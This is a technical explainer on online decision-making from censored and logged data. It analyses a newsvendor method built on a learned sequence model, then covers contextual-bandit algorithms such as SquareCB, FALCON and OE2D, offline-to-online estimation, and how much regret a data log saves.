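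For example, if the order is 60 and a model spreads demand evenly from 0 to 100, a day with sales of 45 has a loss of −log 0.01, or 4.61, and a stockout has a loss of −log 0.4, or 0.92. If the model is right, its average loss is 3.13. A model that spreads demand evenly from 0 to 200 would average 3.32 on the same days, so this loss can detect errors even when the data are censored. But it cannot distinguish models that differ only in how they spread demand above 60.

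The model learns from records of many past products. Given the start of one product's record, it is trained to predict the next observation. As in the uncensored method, its weights stay fixed after deployment.

### One round of the algorithm

Each day, the algorithm fills in every demand it does not know, both hidden past demands and future ones, and orders the critical quantile of the completed series. Take the shop that ordered 8 units on each of five days and sold out on three of them. Its critical ratio is 0.75, and suppose it plans for eight days in total. Here are two series the model might generate on Saturday morning:

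| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales record | sold out | 4 | sold out | 7 | sold out | ? | ? | ? | |
| First completion | 10 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Second completion | 9 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The algorithm keeps the 4 and the 7, because the shop observed those demands exactly. For each sold-out day, it draws a demand above 8. If the model gives demand of 8 or less a probability of 0.4, the algorithm draws a random number between 0.4 and 1 and takes the demand at that quantile. It draws demands for the future days without this constraint. In the first completion, six of the eight demands are 11 or less, so the order is 11.

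The shop uses one completion per day. If it orders 11 on Saturday and demand is 10, it has stock left over and so observes demand exactly. Sunday's completion then starts from a record with one more exact demand. As before, the method is Thompson sampling if the model is perfect.

### The price of an imperfect model

Theorem 1 compares the deployed policy with the ideal one, which uses the true distribution of the missing demands. On each day, take the KL divergence between the true distribution of the whole series, given the record so far, and the model's. Average it over the records that the deployed policy produces, and sum over the T days. Call the total the hidden mismatch, Δ_hidden. Then

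Bayesian regret when deployed ≤ Bayesian regret of ideal Thompson sampling + B′ × √(T × (2 + log V) × Δ_hidden / 2).

The proof sets B′, the range of one day's regret, to B times the larger of h and b. V limits overconfidence, since the probability the model assigns to any set of completed series must be at most V times the true probability.

The proof compares the two policies on the same product. Their records differ only because their orders do, so the divergence between the records is the sum of the daily divergences between the policies' order distributions. Each order depends only on a completed series, so the divergence between the order distributions is at most the divergence between the distributions of completed series. The resulting KL divergence has the model's distribution as its first argument, and the proof uses the assumption about V to convert it to the usual direction.

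The total mismatch Δ_hidden is a sum over days, so if the model's error is κ every day, Δ_hidden is κT and the penalty is linear in T. The penalty would be of order √T if the total mismatch stayed fixed as T grew. With h = 1, b = 4, B = 100, V = 2 and κ = 0.001, the penalty is about 15 per day, while the best order costs 40 per day in the example with demand spread evenly from 0 to 100.

Some errors shrink as the record grows. If the only error is a slightly wrong prior, the daily mismatch in standard cases falls roughly like 1/t, so its sum grows like log T and the penalty grows like √(T log T). If a network has a persistent error, its mismatch does not shrink this way.

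### The regret of the ideal policy

Theorem 2 bounds the first term by order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The difficulty, again, is that the shop never sees its own full cost. However, regret depends only on differences in cost between orders. Subtracting b times the day's demand from every order's cost leaves these differences unchanged and gives

h × order − (b + h) × sales,

which the shop can calculate. Mukherjee and colleagues construct a two-valued random signal with the same average, but the formula above does the job without the extra noise.

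The average of this quantity is a convex function of the order, so choosing an order is a one-dimensional case of bandit convex optimisation, in which a learner minimises an unknown convex function while seeing its value only at the points it tries. *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) had already used a modified form of Thompson sampling to achieve regret of order √T in one dimension for any prior. *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2025) proved the same rate for the unmodified method, and Theorem 2 relies on that result. The 2025 paper also shows that Thompson sampling can fail catastrophically in high dimensions, so the argument may not extend to a shop that must choose many linked orders at once.

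The borrowed theorem covers a learner that sees one number per round, but the shop also sees exact demand on days with leftovers. Thompson sampling with this extra evidence is a different policy, and its regret is not necessarily lower. The guarantee probably still holds because proofs of this type bound the information ratio, which is roughly the squared regret in a round divided by the information that the round provides about the best action. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) derives bounds on this ratio that hold under any posterior, and observing more in a round can only increase the denominator.

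### From observed errors to hidden ones

The hidden mismatch involves demands that nobody saw, so the shop cannot measure it. Theorem 3 bounds it by the observed mismatch, Δ_obs, which is the excess log loss on sales and stockouts:

Δ_hidden ≤ (1 + c × log T)/η × Δ_obs.

The first assumption, maximum-order coverage, is that the deployed policy orders B with probability at least η after every possible record. Demand never exceeds B, so ordering B reveals the day's full demand, and the model's excess loss on such days equals its error on demand itself. These days make up at least a share η of the total, which gives the factor 1/η.

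The second assumption, self-contraction, limits how errors build up while the model generates a series. The error on the s-th generated demand must be at most c/s times the error on the first. Summing 1/s over the series gives the logarithm. With T = 1,000, c = 1 and η = 0.05, the whole factor is about 158.

Self-contraction fails in a simple case. Suppose demand is roughly normal with a known variance, and the model's only fault is a prior centred on the wrong average. After 100 fully observed days, generating another 100 demands reduces the error on the next demand only to about a quarter of its earlier value. With c = 1, the assumption requires a reduction to about a hundredth. Over a horizon of 1,000 days, the hidden mismatch on day 101 is about 92 times the error on that day's demand, but the assumption allows only 7.9 times. A larger c would cover this case, but the c required grows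 with the horizon.

Combining the three theorems gives

regret ≤ order √T + constant × √(T × log T × Δ_obs).

Mukherjee and colleagues describe this as offline quality translating into online performance. Their proof does not quite get there.

### The log and the deployed policy again

Δ_obs is the excess log loss on records that the deployed policy produces. An analyst can measure loss on held-out records from the behaviour policy, but no theorem in the paper connects that loss to Δ_obs.

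The gap between a model's excess loss on the log and in deployment can be large. Suppose past orders never exceeded 60 and true demand is uniform between 0 and 100. A model predicts correctly below 60 but puts 90% of the remaining probability between 60 and 80 and 10% between 80 and 100. Its excess loss is zero on the log but about 0.20 on a day when the deployed policy orders 100. Theorem 3 requires the deployed policy to place some of these orders, even though the log contains none above 60.

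An analyst could close the gap by assuming that the log contains the deployed policy's orders and records often enough, but that would bring back a coverage ratio over whole histories, which can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

### What ordering the maximum costs

Maximum-order coverage also adds regret directly. In the example, ordering 100 costs 10 more per day than the best order of 80, so with η = 0.05 the policy loses at least 0.5 per day on average, or 500 over 1,000 days and 5,000 over 10,000. In general, regret is at least ηT times the average excess cost of the maximum order, so it grows at least linearly in T for any fixed η.

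This doesn't contradict the combined bound, because Δ_obs can grow too. But when the maximum order is worse than the best one by a fixed amount on average, the bound can hold only if Δ_obs grows almost in proportion to T, which makes the penalty linear as well. So with a fixed η, the theorems give sublinear regret only if the maximum order is nearly optimal for nearly every product.

Nothing in the algorithm as written ensures that the condition is met, either. The algorithm orders B only when the critical quantile of a completed series is exactly B. If demand is continuous, this event has probability zero under the true distribution. The assumption about V then requires the model to give it probability zero too, which contradicts the condition. Both could hold if demand equalled B on a substantial share of days. Even then, a policy that learned that some smaller order was best would order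 B less and less often.

A shop could instead order B at random with a probability η that shrinks as the horizon grows. Mukherjee and colleagues do not analyse this variant, but one can adapt the proof of Theorem 1 by giving the ideal policy the same forced orders. If the total Δ_obs stays below a fixed limit and the other assumptions hold, the forced orders add about ηT to regret, and the penalty is of order √(T/η), up to logarithms. The two terms balance when η is about T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). This is sublinear but worse than √T. In the example, a shop with a horizon of 1,000 days would order 100 on about a tenth of them, at an average cost of 1 per day. With a horizon of a million days, the average cost would be 0.1 per day.

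The shop may not need to order the maximum of 100. Hssaine and Sinclair showed that sales identify the best order once the largest past order exceeds the critical quantile. In the example, an order of 81 costs only 0.025 more per day than an order of 80. Theorem 3 requires orders of 100 because it controls errors over the whole demand distribution, including the part above 81, which does not affect the choice of order.

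### Does expected regret depend on the record?

Theorem 1 also assumes that the ideal policy's expected regret on each day, given the record, is the same whatever the record contains. Mukherjee and colleagues call this natural when the environment's randomness is independent of the learner's history. But regret also depends on the policy's order, which it chooses based on the record.

The assumption can hold when the shop sees all demand. For instance, with normal demand of known variance and a normal prior, the learner's uncertainty and the expected regret of Thompson sampling depend only on the number of days observed, not on the demands themselves. With censoring, they also depend on what the shop observed on those days. The shop learns more from ten exact demands than from ten stockouts at a low order, so the expected regret on day eleven will usually differ between the two records.

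The assumption is what puts √T in the penalty. It lets the proof treat daily regrets as a sum of bounded surprises, which partly cancel. Without it, the standard argument uses only the fact that total regret lies between 0 and B′T, and the penalty becomes

B′ × T × √((2 + log V) × Δ_hidden / 2).

A fixed total mismatch then allows a constant loss per day, like the penalty in Cai and colleagues' bound. Sublinear regret would require the total mismatch to shrink towards zero as the horizon grows.

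### Thompson sampling with a known demand family

Thompson sampling can also work without a learned sequence model if the shop knows the family of demand distributions. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studies Weibull demand, where the chance that demand exceeds x is exp(−θx^k). The shop knows the shape k but not θ, and starts with a gamma prior on θ.

The shop updates only two running totals, which start at values set by the prior. The total α counts the days with leftover stock, and β sums sales raised to the power k. Each day, the shop draws θ from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β and orders the critical quantile for that θ. A typical order grows with β/α.

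A stockout raises β but leaves α unchanged, so it pushes later orders up. Suppose k = 1, so that β/α is a rough estimate of average demand. If α = 4 and β = 80, the estimate is 20, and with a critical ratio of 0.8 the typical order is about 32. If the shop then orders only 10 for four days and sells out each time, β rises to 120 and the typical order to about 48. If it had stocked more than 10 and seen a demand of exactly 10 each day, α would also have risen, to 8, and the typical order would have fallen to about 24.

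Chen and colleagues' proof does not establish their claim that regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, for every fixed θ even if the prior is wrong. The proof needs a lower limit on the shop's orders, which they derive from the smallest demand likely to occur in T days. That demand shrinks as T grows, and the bound divides by a power of it. With T = 600 and a critical ratio of 0.9, the initial period the proof sets aside lasts about 20 billion days. The claim is still plausible, since a typical order depends on average past sales, not the smallest.

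Their bound for other demand families is of order √T/(1 − G), where G is the largest probability that an order falls at or below a given demand. To keep G below 1, the shop must order more than the highest possible demand with probability at least 1 − G. This is another form of the maximum-order condition and has the same linear cost.

In simulations with 600 days and 100 runs, the method had lower regret than a confidence-bound policy and an adaptive policy that adjusts its order step by step. It also learned faster than the myopic policy. It can still be true that a myopic shop's total cost is usually within a fraction of a percent of optimal, as found earlier, because a large relative difference in regret may be a small part of total cost. The simulations started α at 4, but the theorem requires more than 26 for this horizon.

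### Experiments with a learned model

Mukherjee and colleagues built their model from Chronos-2, an existing time-series forecasting network. A small trainable network takes Chronos-2's forecasts, along with Kaplan–Meier estimates and summary statistics, and outputs a full demand distribution. The tested policy differs from the one in the theorems. It generates several completed series per day and orders the median of their critical quantiles, which removes much of the random variation that makes Thompson sampling explore. It also starts with three warm-up days, for example ordering the maximum on each.

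The first test used Weibull demand over 600 days, with critical ratios of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98. The learned policy's regret was similar to or slightly lower than that of Thompson sampling with the correct demand family. A myopic policy did much worse at the ratio of 0.5, where the best order sells out half the time. The myopic policy estimated demand only from days without a stockout, which biases the estimates downwards. It is therefore a weaker baseline than a myopic policy that also uses records from stockout days.

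The experiment tested the link between prediction and regret by varying either the number of training tasks or the size of the small network while keeping the online part fixed. Models with a lower censored log loss on held-out records tended to have lower regret. This pattern was clearest for the number of tasks at critical ratios of 0.9 and 0.98. It was weaker and sometimes reversed for network size. The logging policy covered the whole range of orders, so the experiment shows that offline loss is informative when the log has good coverage, but it does not test a log of cautious orders.

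Two further tests lasted 60 days each:

- The model trained on four demand families and then faced a fifth, the Weibull. At the two higher critical ratios, its regret was close to that of Thompson sampling with the correct family. At 0.5 it lost more at the start, but the gap did not keep growing.
- The model trained on Weibull products and then met one with parameters outside the training range. It had much lower regret than Thompson sampling with a prior based on the training products.

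The last test compared average costs on SuperStore, a public set of retail sales records. A lower λ, the largest past order, means heavier censoring. One version of the model was trained on other retail data (pretrained) and another on past seasons of the same data (native).

| Category and λ | Pretrained | Native | Kaplan–Meier | Robust Censored Newsvendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, 1 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 15.1 | 19.9 |
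| Technology, 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Technology, 15 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Furniture, 1 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 16.0 | 19.8 |
| Furniture, 3 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 17.4 |
| Furniture, 15 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Office supplies, 1 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 52.6 | 15.9 |
| Office supplies, 3 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
| Office supplies, 15 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

The paper reports its clearest gains under heavy censoring, and the technology and furniture results are consistent with that. But for office supplies at λ = 1, both versions cost about three times as much as Robust Censored Newsvendor, Hssaine and Sinclair's hedging algorithm. When censoring was light, the pretrained model at best matched the simpler methods. Part of its advantage elsewhere may come from new data, since it adjusts its order every period, while the two methods on the right were designed for a fixed log.

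### Other decisions with the same feedback

Mukherjee and colleagues list other problems their method might extend to. An airline that limits the number of discount seats sees the bookings it accepts but not the requests it turns away. An advertiser with a spending cap sees what it spent but not what it would have spent without the cap. In both cases, a high enough limit reveals the hidden quantity, just as enough stock reveals demand.

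A seller who posts a price sees only whether the buyer accepts it. No single price reveals exactly what the buyer would have paid, so the step in Theorem 3 that relies on a fully revealing action does not carry over to pricing. Expected revenue also may not be concave in the price, in which case the reduction to bandit convex optimisation fails too. Both theorems would therefore need new proofs for pricing.

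## Can an estimator designed for fixed data steer online learning?

The newsvendor guarantee of Mukherjee and colleagues depends on the model's error on records that the deployed policy produces, and their theory does not connect that error to a score on fixed data. Any algorithm that uses a regression model to choose actions has the same problem. Statistical theory guarantees that a model fitted to n independent records will do well on new records from the same source. For example, if one of |F| candidate models is true, least squares has a mean squared error of order log|F|/n. But an online learner changes the source as it runs, because its next action depends on the model it has just fitted.

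### Offline and online error

Let f* be the true reward function, x_t the situation and action in round t, and f̂_t the model fitted to the rounds before t. Offline estimation error scores the latest model on the points used to fit it. Online estimation error scores each model on the point that comes next:

offline error at round t = Σ_{s<t} (f̂_t(x_s) − f*(x_s))²,

online error over T rounds = Σ_{t≤T} (f̂_t(x_t) − f*(x_t))².

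An estimator's offline and online errors can be very different. Suppose an engineer tests identical ropes, which either break at some unknown whole number of kilograms up to 1,000 or hold all these loads. The engineer tries 1 kg, 2 kg, 3 kg and so on, and the rope always holds. A model that predicts the rope will break at 1 kg above the heaviest load so far fits every past test, so its offline error is always zero, but it mispredicts all 1,000 tests. A majority vote among the possibilities that still fit the data would make at most nine mistakes, whatever the order of the loads, because each mistake rules out at least half of them.

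An estimation oracle is a fitting procedure that an algorithm uses as a black box, relying only on a bound on its error. An offline oracle bounds the offline error, and an online oracle bounds the online error on every sequence of points, including sequences that depend on its own predictions. Foster, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* that both errors can be of order log|F| for a finite class F. Least squares achieves this offline, but achieving it online takes a method such as exponential weights, which keeps a separate weight for every candidate. A class described by 1,000 yes-or-no parameters would need about 10³⁰¹ weights.

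### Inverse-gap weighting

A greedy learner can stay wrong for ever, so a model's predictions need a rule that keeps some exploration. Inverse-gap weighting, which Abe and Long introduced in 1999, gives an action less probability the worse its prediction is. If â has the highest prediction among K actions, every other action gets

p(a) = 1 / (K + γ × (f̂(â) − f̂(a))),

and â gets the rest. The parameter γ controls how quickly the probability falls. Here are the results for three actions:

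| Predicted reward | γ = 0 | γ = 20 | γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With γ = 20, for instance, the second action gets 1/(3 + 20 × 0.1) = 0.20 and the third gets 1/(3 + 20 × 0.4) = 0.09.

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, prove that whatever the true rewards are,

expected regret in a round ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) × expected squared error on the action taken.

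A learner that follows this rule can have high regret only if its predictions are noticeably wrong on the actions it takes. Suppose the second action's true reward is 0.8 instead of 0.5. With γ = 20, the expected regret is about 0.20 and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, so the bound is 0.39. The greedy policy also has regret of 0.20, but its squared error is zero because it never takes the action whose reward the model predicts wrongly, so no inequality of this kind can hold for it.

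The proof uses the exact form of the weights. Exploration adds at most (K − 1)/γ to the predicted regret in each round, since each action's probability times its predicted gap is at most 1/γ. But the model may underrate the best action. The more it does so, the larger that action's predicted gap and the less often the algorithm tries it, but 1/p(a) grows only in proportion to γ times the gap. When the proof bounds the error on the best action using its squared error in the data, the gap cancels.

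### SquareCB and the online oracle

SquareCB, Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm, asks an online oracle for predictions in each round, draws an action by inverse-gap weighting and gives the result back to the oracle. Adding up the inequality over T rounds and choosing γ to balance the two terms gives

regret ≤ order √(K × T × online error).

The regret bound has no concentrability coefficient because the error is already measured on the actions the learner takes. For a finite class, regret is of order √(KT log|F|), which is the best possible rate in general. With ten actions, a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem bounds regret at about 0.115 per round over a million rounds.

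The situations can arrive in any order, even an adversarial one. The main assumption is realizability. If instead the best candidate is off by up to ε, the bound rises by at most 5ε√K per round, or about 0.16 for ε = 0.01 and ten actions. An oracle trained on log loss also works, since a bound on excess log loss implies one on squared error.

A large gap between the best action and the others doesn't help as much as it does for simple bandits. Foster and Rakhlin construct problems with two actions, no noise, a gap of 1/4 in every situation and at most √(2T) candidate models, in which every algorithm has regret of at least √T/16.

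SquareCB's weakness is that it needs an online oracle. Its early actions affect the model that chooses its later ones, so the proof needs an error bound that holds for adaptively chosen actions. Efficient online oracles exist for linear models and some other classes, but not in general. Foster and Rakhlin left open whether an offline oracle could achieve the same regret.

### FALCON and the offline oracle

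Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) showed in *Bypassing the Monster* that an estimator designed for fixed data can steer online learning if the situations are independent draws from one distribution. Their algorithm, FALCON, uses the same weights but works in epochs. At the start of each epoch, it fits a model to the earlier data by ordinary least squares, then keeps that model and γ fixed until the epoch ends. If each epoch ends at twice the round where the last one did, the number of fits grows like log T, with about 20 for a million rounds. If the learner knows T in advance, a faster schedule needs only about log log T epochs, or five for a million rounds. Regret is still of order √(KT log|F|), apart from a tiny logarithmic factor.

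Between epochs, γ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of past rounds. The first models are poor, so the algorithm starts by choosing almost at random and concentrates on the better actions as the models improve.

The decision rule doesn't change within an epoch, so the epoch's records are an ordinary log with a known behaviour policy, and standard theory limits the next model's average error on it. The next epoch follows a different policy, which would normally raise the coverage problem, but the weights already address it. In the example with γ = 20, if the next model has a root mean squared error of 0.02 on the epoch's records, its error on an action is at most 0.02/√p(a), or about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07 for the three actions. The limit is loosest for the action that seemed worst, 0.4 below the best, where accuracy matters least. If the old model had badly underrated that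 action, the 9% of rounds that chose it would have revealed this.

For the general argument, take any policy and average 1/p over situations, where p is the probability that FALCON takes the policy's action. This average measures how poorly the epoch's data cover the policy. The weights keep it at or below

K + γ × (the policy's predicted regret).

Simchi-Levi and Xu then show by induction over epochs that, with high probability, every policy's predicted regret is at most twice its true regret plus 5.15K/γ, and its true regret is at most twice its predicted regret plus the same term. The best policy has zero true regret, so the average inverse probability of its actions is at most 6.15K in every epoch, or about 62 with ten actions. This is the kind of single-policy coverage that a pessimistic learner needs from its log, and FALCON provides it without taking the best policy as input.

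A variant, FALCON+, works with any regression method that has a known error guarantee and fits each model only to data from the latest epoch. If ε is the guaranteed mean squared error after T records, FALCON+'s regret per round is typically of order √(Kε). The bound for a greedy policy on a fixed log was 2√(Cε), so the number of actions K replaces the concentrability coefficient C.

This makes FALCON the clearest case in which accuracy on past data carries over to regret, but the learner must collect those data by the prescribed rule. The learner also needs a valid bound on the regression's error to set γ. The constants in the proof are too large to be practical. With ten actions, a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the regret bound stays above 1 per round until the learner has about ten million records.

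### The Decision-Estimation Coefficient

Inverse-gap weighting is one solution to a more general problem, which is to find action probabilities whose regret is low unless the outcomes would expose the model's errors. The Decision-Estimation Coefficient (DEC), which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced in 2021, measures how well any probabilities can do this. For rewards in a single situation, it is

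DEC = min over p, max over f of E[ f(a_f) − f(a) − γ × (f̂(a) − f(a))² ],

where a_f is the best action if f is the truth and E averages over actions a drawn from p. The learner picks p, and then an opponent picks the true reward function f from the class. The first two terms are the immediate regret. The last term is a credit for information, since a truth far from the model's predictions on the actions taken will show up in the data.

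If the learner uses the minimising probabilities in every round,

regret ≤ T × DEC + γ × online error.

With K unrelated actions, the DEC is of order K/γ, which again gives SquareCB's rate. If rewards are linear in d features, the DEC is of order d/γ, regardless of the number of actions.

The definition of the DEC extends to sequential problems, where a decision is a whole policy, an outcome is a whole run, and a distance between probability distributions replaces the squared error. A common choice is the squared Hellinger distance, which is never larger than the KL divergence, so a bound on excess log loss also bounds it. With this distance, the DEC also gives lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm.

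### An offline counterpart

The credit in the DEC depends on the current model's error on the current action, which only an online oracle limits. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, replace it with a term for coverage. How well actions drawn from p cover another distribution of actions, λ, depends on the ratio

(average of f − f′ under λ)² / (ε + average of (f − f′)² under p),

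where ε is a small constant. Coverage(p, λ) is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of models f and f′ in the class, so a low value is good. It closely resembles the transfer factor of Nguyen-Tang and Arora, and in the earlier example of drug doses it is also about 4.

The Decision-Offline Estimation Coefficient (DOEC) is then

DOEC = min over p, max over λ of [ f̂(λ) − f̂(p) + Coverage(p, λ)/γ ],

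where f̂(λ) is the average predicted reward under λ. Qin and Zhang call the minimising p an exploitative F-design. An F-design is a set of probabilities that covers every alternative as evenly as possible, for a learner that only wants information. The exploitative version also favours actions with high predictions. It covers the most promising alternatives best, as FALCON's weights do.

For unrelated actions, the coverage of a single action a is at most 1/p(a), and Qin and Zhang use this simpler bound. In the three-action example with γ = 20, the minimising probabilities are about 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, and the objective is exactly K/γ = 0.15. FALCON's probabilities of 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09 give an objective of 0.21, which still yields a guarantee of the same order.

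Their algorithm, OE2D, follows FALCON's epochs but uses this design in each round. In three settings the coefficient is of order D/γ, and regret is of order √(D × T × log|F|), apart from logarithmic factors:

| Setting | D |
|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | K |
| Rewards linear in d known features, with weights that can vary by situation | d |
| Comparison with the average of the best share h of actions | 1/h |

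A site with 100,000 articles and 50 features per article therefore has a D of 50, which cuts the bound by a factor of about 45. If no features are available, the site can compare itself with the average of its best 1% of articles, which gives a D of 100. As with FALCON, the number of regressions grows like log T, or log log T if the learner knows T. An earlier general method for large action sets needed a regression in every round.

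Computing the design can be hard because the exact coverage requires a search over all pairs of models. In the three settings, simple upper bounds avoid this search. Qin and Zhang give a general procedure for building a design, but its guarantee can be far too pessimistic when a few actions are unusually informative. Suppose one of a million actions is good, and 20 further actions reveal the binary digits of its index. The true DOEC is small because trying those 20 actions is enough to identify the good one, but the general guarantee grows with the number of actions.

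OE2D's guarantee also holds when the mix of situations changes by a limited amount. If no situation becomes more than A times as common as in a fixed reference distribution, the bound grows by a factor of A^1.5, which is about 2.8 when A is 2.

The proof bounds regret in each situation by the models' errors in that situation. Qin and Zhang suggest that this could help guarantee good treatment for every patient. An ordinary regression bounds only the average error over patients, so a guarantee for every patient would need a stronger oracle.

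The two coefficients are related by

DEC ≤ DOEC + 1/γ + γε,

and any probabilities that achieve a low DOEC also achieve a low DEC. A design that works with offline regression therefore works with an online oracle too. Qin and Zhang do not prove the converse, and they leave open whether a large DOEC implies high regret for every algorithm.

### Turning any offline estimator into an online one

FALCON and OE2D avoid online estimation by controlling which actions enter the data. Foster, Han and colleagues instead convert offline estimates into online ones. In their set-up, the learner sees the past points and every model an offline oracle has produced, but not the outcomes. A learner that saw the outcomes could ignore the oracle and run an online method directly, so hiding them isolates what offline estimates alone can provide.

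Let β be the limit on the oracle's offline error. The conversion method, Version Space Averaging, keeps every candidate that stays within β of each past model on the points used to fit that model. The true function always survives. The method then predicts with a randomly chosen survivor. If survivors often disagree with the truth on a new point, the later models rule many of them out, so

online error ≤ order (β + 1) × log|F|.

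Least squares has a β of order log|F|, so the conversion roughly squares the error. With a million candidates, log|F| is about 14 and the converted error is of order 200. In a contextual bandit, the resulting regret bound is about √14 ≈ 3.7 times FALCON's, ignoring logarithms of T. Foster and colleagues prove that, for some classes, a learner with access only to the estimates cannot avoid this extra factor.

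Without the past points, a method that uses only the latest model, or even all past models, can have an error proportional to the number of candidates rather than to its logarithm. In the rope example, that means about 1,000 mistakes instead of nine.

Using the latest model directly works better when a single distribution covers all policies reasonably well. Coverability is the lowest concentrability coefficient that any one log could have for all policies at once. In a contextual bandit, it is at most K. For the lock that needs 20 correct presses, it is at most 4, because each step has two states and two buttons. By comparison, the log of random presses had a coefficient of about a million.

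When coverability is low, offline estimates used without conversion have an online error of order √(βT), up to logarithms and factors for coverability and the horizon. In contextual bandits, this gives regret of order T^(3/4), which is sublinear but worse than √T. Foster and colleagues show that the √(βT) error is unavoidable for some sequences of policies, even with two actions. FALCON achieves √T regret because it also controls the sequence of policies.

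### Can a fast algorithm do the conversion?

Version Space Averaging must check every candidate, so it is too slow for large classes. Foster and colleagues prove that no fast method works for every class, assuming the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and which modern cryptography depends on. Their proof uses classes for which an efficient offline oracle makes no errors on past data. Any polynomial-time conversion is still wrong on at least a quarter of the points on average, while a slow method makes a bounded number of mistakes, however many rounds there are. The result covers oracles that can return models from outside the class, and they leave open whether it extends to oracles that cannot.

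The exception is conditional density estimation, where the model predicts the whole distribution of outcomes, as a model trained on log loss does. Suppose an efficient online algorithm exists for a learner that sees the outcomes. Foster and colleagues convert it into one that sees only offline estimates:

- For each past point, the learner averages the predictions of the next N models. These models have all used that point's outcome, so on average they predict it well.
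- The averages arrive N rounds late, so the learner runs N copies of the online algorithm, each of which handles every N-th round.
- The copies need outcomes, so the learner draws artificial ones from the averaged predictions.

The artificial outcomes are good substitutes because the predicted distributions are close to the true ones. Predicting the average reward accurately would not be enough, since many distributions have the same average. The conversion is fast but loses accuracy. With a good choice of N, its online error is typically of order √(βT), which for β = 14 and a million rounds is about 3,700 before constants, compared with about 200 for the slow method.

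### Which part is statistical and which is computational?

For finite classes, offline and online estimation differ mainly in computation. A learner that sees the raw outcomes can reach an error of order log|F| in either setting, but the general online method has to track every candidate. The impossibility proof builds on a 1994 result by Blum, who constructed classes that are easy to learn from random examples but hard to learn online. Seeing the outcomes would not make these classes easier, because online learning itself is hard for them. The conditional density result is consistent with this because it assumes an efficient online algorithm. Learning only from offline estimates can also increase the error, by at most a factor of order log|F|.

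With infinite classes, some of the difference is statistical and remains even with unlimited computing power. Suppose the ropes can break at any real-valued load. After 1,000 tests at random loads, a model that fits every result is wrong on at most about 0.2% of new loads on average. But if someone always chooses a load in the middle of the range still in doubt, no method can do better than guessing. For yes-or-no predictions, Foster and colleagues show that online learning from offline estimates is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes that a well-chosen sequence can force, and for these ropes it is infinite.

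In a contextual bandit with independently drawn situations, the learner affects only the actions. FALCON keeps every action's probability high enough for ordinary regression to work, so neither penalty remains, apart from the factor for the number of actions. In sequential problems, the learner's actions also affect later situations. Foster and colleagues obtain near-optimal regret there from offline estimates, up to the extra factor of log|F|, but their general algorithm is not efficient. A fast version needs both an efficient online density estimator and an efficient way to solve the minimisation in the DEC.

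## How much regret does logged data save once learning continues online?

FALCON and the other algorithms in the last section collect all their own data, but most organisations start with a log. If they keep learning after deployment, the log can leave some decisions unsettled and only has to replace some of the exploration the learner would otherwise do. Some kinds of log replace much more exploration than others.

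### Which records save exploration

For UCB, the standard online rule, old and new records shrink an action's confidence interval equally. If a worse action earns Δ less than the best one on average, UCB stops trying it once its interval extends less than Δ/2 either side of its average. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* gives the resulting bound for bandits:

regret ≤ Σ Δ × max(2L/Δ² − logged records of the action, 0) + Σ Δ,

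where the sums run over the worse actions and L is a logarithmic term.

For example, suppose two actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time over 10,000 rounds. For a bound that holds with 98% probability, L is about 23.7, so UCB may try the worse action about 4,700 times, for a regret of about 470. A thousand logged records of the worse action reduce this regret by 100, and 4,700 records remove nearly all of it.

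Records of the best action don't appear in the formula. They let the learner estimate that action's success rate precisely, but the learner still has to check that the other action isn't better. An expert's log contains mostly the best action, so it saves UCB almost no regret. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove a nearly matching lower bound for algorithms that do reasonably well on every bandit.

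They also calculate the worst-case regret over all possible rewards, which is of order T/√τ. Here τ is the smallest number of records any action would have if each of the T online rounds went to the action with the fewest records so far. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret is 100 without logged data. A log of 10,000 records spread evenly over the actions reduces it to 30, but 10,000 records of a single action reduce it only to 95.

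### Logged prices

A similar effect occurs in pricing, where each price also gives information about the others. Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Online Pricing with Offline Data*, study a seller whose demand falls linearly with price, with an unknown level and slope. The seller has n past sales records and then sets prices for T periods. Let g be the distance between the average logged price and the best price, and σ the standard deviation of the logged prices. Apart from logarithms and one corner case, the lowest achievable regret is of order

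min( √T, T / (nσ² + min(n, T) × g²) ).

If every logged price was the same, σ is zero. For 10,000 periods, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

| Logged records | g = 0.5 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 16 | 100 |

Small logs do not reduce regret, medium ones reduce it a lot, and the reduction stops growing once the log exceeds T records. Bu and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. Once the log is large, halving the distance g quadruples the regret, a relationship they call the inverse-square law.

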